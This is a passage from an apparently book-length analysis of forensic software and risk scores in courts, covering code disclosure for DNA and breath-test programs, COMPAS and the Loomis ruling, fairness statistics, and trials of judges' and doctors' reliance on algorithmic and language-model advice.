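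Adams examined the code and, according to briefs that the New Jersey Appellate Division summarized in *Pickett*, found that the program contained coding errors and did not follow the method the city had tested in its validation studies. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the court that the software contained an undisclosed function that tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt, and that its method did not match the one its users had described in sworn testimony and peer-reviewed articles. The medical examiner had used FST in thousands of prosecutions and announced after the code's release that it would phase the program out.

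These accounts come from people who were arguing for disclosure, and the opinion does not include the laboratory's side. But the main finding does not depend on anyone's views about good programming. If the program used in casework differs from the one scientists validated, the validation studies did not test the casework program.

The court also cited STRmix, but its evidence there is weaker. Heimdahl and Matthews said a code review had found at least 13 faults, one of which affected 60 criminal cases and required new likelihood ratios in 24. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) replied that some of the briefs' statements about its software were wrong.

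### What each kind of inspection can find

Cybergenetics calls requests for its code a "gambit" by lawyers who cannot find fault with its tests. The company argues that scientists judge a method by its results and that users run the finished program, never the code. *Chun* partly supports this argument, because independent experts read the Alcotest's code and missed the fuel-cell routine. Code review depends on the reviewer's skill and reveals little about how often a program is wrong.

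Running a program can also uncover problems unrelated to its code. In *Caneiro*, the defense lawyer's rerun cast doubt on an analyst's exclusion, which reading the code would not have done.

But a test finds a fault only if one of the samples triggers it. The Alcotest's storage error occurred only when there were three breaths and the lowest acceptable reading was in one particular position. A technician could check the machine against known solutions for years without producing that combination. Heimdahl and Matthews said of TrueAllele that correct results on the tested samples do not rule out wrong results on different ones. DNA mixtures vary far more than breath samples, so there are more cases that testing could miss.

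Software also changes after scientists have tested it. The nonprofit Upturn told the New Jersey judges that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the State had cited. In New York, Perlin testified that the program had gone through 25 version numbers since 1999 and that his team had made no effort to preserve the older versions. A defendant who wants to know whether the tests covered the software used on his sample needs at least the version number and the change log. The Third Circuit treated the log as a reason to deny access to the code, but a log records only the faults the company has already found.

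Murphy (2024) takes a harder line than any appeals court has, arguing in *Give Me Liberty or Give Me the Source Code* that TrueAllele fails nearly every part of the Daubert test, partly because nobody independent of its developers has validated it. The New York majority cited four independent studies, which count against the strongest version of that claim but do not show whether the code does what the published method describes.

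Defendants should at least be able to run the software in any case that depends on its result. This burdens the company little and does not expose its code, so the refusals in *Chubbs* and *Dominguez* are hard to justify by secrecy. The case for reading the code is strongest when a program is new, when its maker has changed it since the last validation, or when its results are far from those of another method. One thorough review of each version, with findings every later defendant could use, would do more than a new dispute in every trial.

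### Who pays for the inspection

New Jersey tried to repeat the *Chun* approach with the Alcotest 9510, the replacement for the older machine. In May 2023 the state supreme court took up the case of a driver, Colleen Cunningham, appointed a judge to examine the new machine's reliability, and put limits on drunk-driving cases that relied on it.

For the next two years the parties argued mainly about money. Cunningham said she should not have to pay for experts on behalf of every driver in the state. The judge agreed, but the supreme court set his order aside. The public defender's office found her ineligible for help. In July 2025 the court ordered the State to pay for daily transcripts but again declined to make it pay for her experts, and Cunningham withdrew her challenge.

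The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Notice and Order* (2025) dismissed the case on December 19 without ruling on whether the Alcotest 9510 is reliable. The court considered hiring experts itself or continuing without a named defendant, but rejected both because they would cause more delay. Prosecutions based on the machine's results have resumed. Any driver may still challenge those results, but must find a way to pay for experts.

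## Deciding how much weight a risk score may carry

Prosecutors usually have to satisfy a judge that a DNA program is reliable before a jury hears its result. At sentencing, however, judges in many American courts can read a risk score without holding a hearing on its accuracy, because the rules of evidence do not apply at that stage. Courts that doubt these scores have mostly let judges see them but tried to limit how much weight they carry.

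### Predictions that were wrong most of the time

In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. State law then required a death sentence if the same jury found that he had killed deliberately and would probably commit further violent crimes. Two psychiatrists who had not examined him testified for the prosecution that he would. Each answered a long hypothetical question about a man with Barefoot's record, which included four earlier convictions, none for violence. One, James Grigson, put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury deliberated for an hour and made both findings.

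In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court that psychiatrists get about two in three long-term predictions of violence wrong, a positive predictive value of about 33%. The Court upheld the death sentence anyway. Justice White wrote that nobody had claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". He reasoned that bail, sentencing and parole all depend on predicting behavior, and that if jurors may make such predictions unaided, they may also hear experts on them. He expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak testimony.

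That safeguard did little for Barefoot. His lawyer asked the psychiatrists about the unfavorable studies but called no expert, and Texas law offered poor defendants $500 for investigation and experts combined. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, warned that jurors would treat the testimony as science and said that a layperson with the relevant statistics could predict violence at least as well as a psychiatrist. The majority ruled only on the constitutional question, so the case did not settle whether such testimony would pass an admissibility test like the one set in Daubert ten years later.

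Blackmun's remark about statistics is also the best argument for risk-assessment instruments. Researchers can measure how often a score is wrong, which they could not do with Grigson's certainty.

### Indiana: a score as a supplement

Anthony Malenchik was 20 and had a long record when he pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department had scored him on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers factors including criminal history, work, family and companions. His score of 41 put him in the high-risk category. A second questionnaire indicated he probably had a substance dependence disorder. The judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

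In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld Malenchik's sentence and encouraged judges to use risk scores. A score may help a judge decide whether to suspend a sentence, how to design probation and what treatment to order, but it is not an aggravating or mitigating circumstance and should not determine the length of the sentence. The court based this limit partly on the LSI-R's manual, which says the instrument was "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

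The rule also stops defendants from claiming credit for a good score. Case Clips (2010), a weekly digest of Indiana appellate opinions, summarizes a companion case, *J.S. v. State*, in which the supreme court found that the trial judge had not erred by disregarding the defendant's score.

The length of a sentence is hard to separate in practice from the way a person serves it. Under *Malenchik*, a score may influence a judge's decision to suspend two years of a six-year term, which cuts the prison time by a third.

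The court also could not establish exactly how the trial judge had used the scores, because the transcript lacked punctuation at the key point. He may have meant that the risk of reoffending was "quite high according to" the two instruments, or he may have mentioned them only to introduce a treatment plan. The justices upheld the sentence because he had given enough other reasons for it.

### State v. Loomis

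Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) as its statewide risk assessment tool in 2012. Northpointe had designed it to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. In August 2013 a judge in La Crosse used it when sentencing Eric Loomis.

Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterward, and pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, prosecutors dropped the three charges related to the shooting, but the judge could still take them into account.

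According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS scored Loomis's risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently, each on a scale of 1 to 10. All three scores put him at high risk. The presentence report that included them warned that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. According to Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, the prosecutor nevertheless cited all three as factors in choosing the sentence.

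Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

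Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process because it denied him a sentence based on accurate information, denied him an individualized sentence, and took his gender into account.

In State v. Loomis, the defendant argued that he could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS scores because Northpointe kept its method for weighing the factors a trade secret. The court replied that he could dispute the scores and verify the 21 questions and answers about his record, which included 12 earlier arrests. Loomis could therefore see the scores and many of the inputs, but not how the scores were calculated. Evidence from other states was mixed. New York had tested COMPAS and found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard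 of 0.70 for predictive accuracy, but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed a validation study on its own population.

The second claim concerned group data. COMPAS, like Burgess's parole tables, scores a person by the record of similar people. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offense. The court accepted the scores because a judge weighs them alongside facts about the individual. It noted that the department expects its staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases, and said it expected judges to use similar discretion.

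Because COMPAS's method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis believed that it counted gender as a risk factor, while the State said that it only compared each person with others of the same gender. The court held that using gender makes the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. He had not raised an equal-protection claim, which would have been a more natural challenge to the practice.

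The court therefore upheld the sentence and set limits for later cases. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score may inform the decision whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the determinative factor. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and include five written cautions:

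- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
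- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

These cautions are accurate, but a judge who reads all five does not learn how often a high score is wrong. Without that number, the judge knows to give the score less weight but not how much less. Researchers have to test separately whether such warnings change sentences at all.

The limits also fit the facts of the case poorly. Judge Horne had cited the scores in ruling out probation, and for a defendant like Loomis the alternative to probation was prison. The court allowed this because it treated whether a defendant can be supervised safely as a separate question from whether to imprison him, although a judge decides both in the same ruling.

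### "Consider" and "rely"

Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, due process allows a court to consider a score, which means observing it and weighing it with other factors, but not to rely on it, which means depending on it.

The main evidence that Judge Horne had considered the COMPAS score without relying on it was his own statement. Seventeen months after the sentencing, at a hearing on Loomis's challenge, he said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

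It is hard to see how an appeals court could check a judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the risk score. A judge defending a past sentence has a reason to believe this, and even a candid judge may not know how the score affected his thinking. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. This means that the other factors could have justified the sentence, but not that the judge would have imposed it based on them alone. Judge Horne also said that the score had "reinforced" his view of the other factors, which means he gave it some weight.

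Requiring independent support does not solve the problem, because a COMPAS score rests largely on criminal history. A defendant with a high score will usually have a record that could justify a severe sentence by itself. The overlap also risks double counting. Suppose a judge concludes from the record that a defendant is as likely to reoffend as not, or odds of 1 to 1. If a high score has a likelihood ratio of 2, the judge might move to odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. That step is valid only if the score adds information the judge has not already used. If the score mostly reflects the record, the odds should barely change. The Indiana Supreme Court held that overlap with other evidence does not disqualify a score, but it did not explain how a judge should avoid counting the same arrests twice.

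Justice Abrahamson, who joined the majority opinion, wanted judges to evaluate COMPAS's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the justices themselves did not understand the tool. They had asked both lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet had refused a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Her proposal would give an appeals court a record to review, although a judge could recite the weaknesses and still give the score too much weight. A stricter rule would require the judge to record a provisional sentence before seeing the score and then explain any change, so that an appeals court could see the score's effect without relying on the judge's account of it.

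### The dispute over racial error rates

The caution about minority offenders refers partly to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which the news organization ProPublica published seven weeks before the *Loomis* ruling. ProPublica matched the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with their later criminal records. It treated a medium or high score, 5 or more out of 10, as a prediction that the person would be arrested again within two years. The table shows the results for Black and white defendants. The base rates and the shares scored medium or high come from ProPublica's published counts.

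| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate (1 − sensitivity) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio of a medium or high score | 1.6 | 2.2 |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who were, white defendants were far more likely to have had a low score.

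Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. A medium or high score was right about 60% of the time whatever the defendant's race, so a judge could read it the same way for everyone. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) summarizes the related objection that comparing false-positive rates is misleading without accounting for how common reoffending is in each group.

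Both sides were describing the same data correctly. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that the two kinds of equality conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that her result holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes. If p is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value, then:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − miss rate)

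The formula comes from counting people. A share p of the group reoffends, and the tool flags a fraction (1 − miss rate) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so wrong flags make up p × (1 − miss rate) × (1 − PPV) / PPV of the group. Dividing this by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

A risk tool might have a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in every group, meaning that 60% of the people it flags reoffend and it fails to flag 35% of those who reoffend. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, it would correctly flag 325 of the 500 who reoffend and wrongly flag about 217 of the 500 who do not, or 43%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 35%, it would correctly flag about 228 of the 350 who reoffend and wrongly flag about 152 of the 650 who do not, or 23%. Because the base rates differ, the tool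 cannot have the same false positive rate in both groups if its predictive value and miss rate are equal across them.

By the same calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for about 16 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false-positive rates in Broward. For all defendants together, the predictive value was 61% and the miss rate was 37%. A tool with those figures for both races would have had false-positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the remaining gap reflects the lower miss rate for Black defendants, and a single cut-off also tends to produce a lower miss rate in the group with the higher base rate.

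According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false-positive and miss rates, so the racial gap in those rates remains, but it does inflate the predictive value. With the corrected reoffending rate and the same error rates, about 52% of medium and high scores would have been right, not 61%.

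The formula also assumes that the recorded base rates are accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the recorded base rate for Black defendants is too high, and equal predictive value means only that the scores predict arrests equally well. They analyzed the COMPAS data with causal methods and found racial bias in the data, which models like COMPAS then made worse. They conclude that correcting for bias need not make predictions less accurate, because rearrest is a distorted measure of reoffending. This is a serious objection to Northpointe's defense, but the same lack of data on who commits crimes means that nobody can say how far the arrest figures differ from actual offending.

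A court can equalize false-positive rates between groups by using a different cut-off for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, where lowering the second group's cut-off raises its false-positive rate to the first group's 27%. But this wrongly flags more people in the second group and gives different labels to some people with the same estimated risk. If the groups were races, the practice would be very hard to defend under American equal-protection law. The same work argues that equal false-positive rates matter most for detention, where each false positive is a person held who would not have offended, while a doctor reading a clinical score needs good calibration above all. Neither view follows from the mathematics, so a legislature or court has to choose.

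Across all defendants in Broward County, a medium or high COMPAS score multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.9, the same factor by which an alert from the first Epic sepsis model raised the odds of sepsis in Michigan. The Broward results also support the Wisconsin ruling on gender. The county did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, and 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, so a judge who took a high score to mean the same risk for both would have overestimated the women's risk.

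The violence score deserves the least weight, because violent crime has a low base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for this score and a predictive value of 47% in Broward County, where the base rate was 17.3% under a broad definition. Rearrest for a violent felony before trial is much rarer, typically 2% to 5%. At those rates the score's predictive value would be only 8% to 18%, and at 2% a court would detain 12 or 13 people to prevent one offense. Those figures are worse than the one-in-three accuracy that the psychiatrists' own association reported in *Barefoot*. The comparison is loose, because the best of the psychiatric studies covered people who had already been violent, among whom the base rate was presumably higher.

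### Other ways to limit a score

In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled on a defendant's access to his risk assessment rather than directly limiting the weight of the score. A trial judge had used an LSI-R assessment to set John Walls's conditions of probation but had let him see only a summary of the result. The appeals court held that this violated due process, because Walls could not challenge the information behind the decision without the full assessment, including his recorded answers. This right is most useful for instruments like the LSI-R, on which a probation officer rates subjective matters such as a person's attitudes. It does not help a defendant whose answers are correct but whose score is misleading.

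Iowa's court of appeals ordered new sentencing hearings in *State v. Guise* and *State v. Gordon* after trial judges used risk scores. In December 2018, the Iowa Supreme Court overturned those rulings. It declined to decide whether the scores violated due process because neither defendant had raised the issue at sentencing. Iowa defense lawyers therefore have to challenge a score at the sentencing hearing.

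Canada's Supreme Court placed the burden of validation on the institution that uses the tools. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in federal prison, objected that the prison service had assessed him with five instruments that nobody had shown to be accurate for Indigenous prisoners. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the court ruled that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. Officials had known about the concern for years but had not done the research to resolve it. The court did not ban the tools, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, but it treated the missing validation as a breach of the law by the agency. In *Loomis*, the same gap led only to a written caution that each sentencing judge had to interpret.

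Recent legislation has focused on keeping a person in charge. A 2025 Virginia statute requires a human to make detention, sentencing and parole decisions, even when an AI tool makes a recommendation. The sentencing in *Loomis* would have met that requirement. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The word "solely" leaves room for scores that a judge weighs along with facts about a person's past offenses.

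The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a woman who had been refused a loan and asked the German credit-rating company SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA withheld its weighting as a trade secret and said that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions. The court reasoned that if it accepted this argument, neither company would owe her the law's protections, because SCHUFA would claim to have decided nothing and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court added that a person in this position is entitled to an intelligible explanation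 of how the company used their data to reach the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

The regulation does not govern criminal sentencing, but the *SCHUFA* case suggests a better way to distinguish considering a score from relying on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. This finding describes a pattern of decisions, so it does not depend on any banker's account of his reasoning. A court reviewing a sentence could ask for the same kind of evidence, by comparing the sentences a judge has given to people with similar records and different scores.

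## What professionals do with the scores they are given

Researchers have compared judges' and doctors' decisions with and without a tool's output. The *Loomis* cautions and the FDA's independent-review criterion both rely on professionals to weigh an output before acting on it. AHRQ warns that the assumption that people review AI output effectively and consistently "does not always hold true".

A professional can misuse an output by following it when it is wrong (**over-reliance**) or ignoring it when it is right (**under-reliance**). Automation bias is the best-known cause of over-reliance. A warning that makes doctors distrust a tool may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Disagreeing with a tool is not a failure in itself, because the tool is sometimes wrong.

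### Judges

After Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. The Intercept (2020) reports this finding from a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson and adds that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Because the comparison follows one state over time, other changes in its courts may explain part of the 13-point rise.

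Virginia judges used risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first circulated in 2019, found that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. It found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time. The published version (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had goals other than the one the algorithm served. These departures are not necessarily errors, since a sentence is also meant to punish. *Judging Risk* found that judges varied widely in how they used the Virginia instrument, and a survey in the same work found them divided over whether risk assessment belongs in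 sentencing.

Some judges use scores mainly to defend decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which drew on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they invoked scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive measures. If so, a judge's written reasons are a poor guide to how much the score influenced the decision, because an appeals court would read about the score when it supported a harsh decision but might not otherwise.

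The best evidence comes from a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying a deposit. The trial randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the assessment.

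*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The percentages below come from its counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
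| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation about 75% of the time when the judge saw it and 70% of the time in the control group, where the judge did not, so the PSA changed only about one decision in 18. It changed who had to pay bail more than how many people did. An earlier paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), also found little overall effect, but it found signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would partly cancel out in an average.

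It is harder to tell whether the PSA improved the decisions. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after release on a signature bond. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose two randomly assigned groups each have 1,000 people, of whom about 750 would commit no crime if released. If the judge releases 600 of those 750 in one group and 620 in the other, the second group had about 20 fewer unnecessary bail decisions, although nobody can say which people they involved.

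Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the PSA was available. They also estimated that following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary bail orders. The judge alone did better than the PSA alone when an unnecessary bail order was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The open-source language model Llama 3, given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge.

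The Dane County judge who often rejected the recommendation was therefore not under-relying on it overall. The researchers present these interim data from one county as an illustration of their method, but the data fit the wider literature. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, finds that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

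Doctors are much easier to sway in experiments that give them wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

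*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on false alarms, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. Alongside the mammogram results, the table shows this experiment's results for scans on which the AI had marked a false aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
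|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected readers from wrong suggestions only in the brain-scan experiment. Each figure in that experiment is based on only 30 readings. Very experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The mammogram study probably overstates the danger in a clinic, because its system was simulated and gave bad advice on 30% of the later images.

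AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. Readers fixed their eyes on these images less often and for less time, which may help explain the drop. A reminder to use their own judgment might be enough if readers looked as carefully as usual and then deferred to the AI, but they can't have a judgment of their own about a spot they haven't looked at.

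Language models produce a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

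Physicians offered flawed AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, and it was 18 points for the top-choice diagnosis alone. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14-point gap is an average over six cases, only three of which had errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it was about 28 points per flawed case, still less than the 37 to 60 points lost in the mammogram study. The remaining difference could be due to the voluntary use of ChatGPT, the training, or written cases giving doctors more to reason from than images do.

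Both experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice, so neither shows how much harm wrong advice does compared with no advice. Some of the gap between the groups comes from the help that correct advice gave. To separate that help from the harm from wrong advice, researchers need to know what each doctor thought before seeing the output.

### Doctors who ignore right advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, for 736 decisions in all. Each physician answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

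Physicians often failed to follow the model when it was right and often abandoned correct answers when it was wrong. In 171 decisions the physician was initially wrong and the model was right, and in 61 of them (36%) the physician did not adopt the right answer. In 48 decisions the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, and in 17 of them (35%) the physician gave up the right answer. Accuracy still rose because the first situation was more than three times as common as the second. If the model had been less accurate, or the physicians had made fewer mistakes initially, the same habits would have improved accuracy much less.

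Whether the physician thought that a citation supported the model's answer made a large difference:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance: physician wrong, model right, right answer not adopted | 28 of 121 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Over-reliance: physician right, model wrong, right answer given up | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

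The physicians had good reason to trust supporting citations, because the model was right on 93% of questions when most raters found one and on 66% when they did not. But when a wrong answer came with a source that seemed to support it, checking the source made the mistake more convincing. This is awkward for rules that rely on clinicians to check a tool's sources. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers did not assign citations at random. Physicians who already believed an answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

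Earlier trials had found signs of under-reliance. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians, some of whom could use GPT-4. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources. Distrust may not fully explain why access didn't help more, since a doctor who asks a poor question never sees the right answer and so cannot reject it.

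Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It also reports that about 75% of studies find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The mammogram result may reflect the same tendency, since a radiologist who trusts her own eye will reject more bad suggestions and probably more good ones too.

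### Measuring both failures

A hospital can calculate both rates if it records, for each case, the professional's answer before seeing the output, the output itself, the final decision, and what later proved to be true.

over-reliance rate = cases where the professional switched to the tool's wrong answer / cases where the professional was right at first and the tool was wrong

under-reliance rate = cases where the professional did not adopt the tool's right answer / cases where the professional was wrong at first and the tool was right

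Many institutions will not have recorded the first answer. They may have an override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, but it is easy to misread. Only 12% of alerts from the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan were right, so a doctor who dismissed 88 of every 100 could have been right about all of them. To interpret the rate, the hospital has to count how many patients whose alerts were dismissed had sepsis. For drug-safety alerts, a pharmacist can review a sample of overrides and judge how many were justified.

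Over-reliance is harder to find because nothing looks wrong when a doctor and a tool agree. One way to find it is to have another clinician assess a sample of cases in which the doctor accepted the tool's output. The second clinician does this without seeing the output, since seeing it may lead them to make the same mistake.

An institution can measure how much a tool changes decisions by withholding its output in randomly chosen cases, as in Dane County. Where that is unacceptable, it can compare cases just above and below the alert threshold. At Michigan, a score of six set off an alert and a score of five did not, although patients with those scores must have been much alike. If doctors treated the two groups very differently, the alert was probably the reason. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that earlier researchers have used such thresholds and the staggered introduction of tools to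 study the effect of algorithms.

Court records show what released people did but not what detained people would have done. A court can count the people who were arrested after it released them despite a high score, but not the people it detained unnecessarily, so its records tend to make ignoring a score look worse than following it. Hospitals have a milder version of this problem when early treatment prevents the condition that the tool predicted.

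### What reduces the errors

Training and explanations have not been enough to stop professionals from following bad advice. The physicians in Pakistan still followed it after 20 hours of instruction. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw visual explanations of the AI's reasoning.

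A more promising remedy is to tell doctors which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a colored traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

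The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself, because models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes. The traffic light is itself a probabilistic decision aid, which a doctor can trust too much or too little.

The remedy people propose most readily is to have professionals decide before they see the output, because this forces them to form a view. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterward. The 3-point difference between the two orders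 was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

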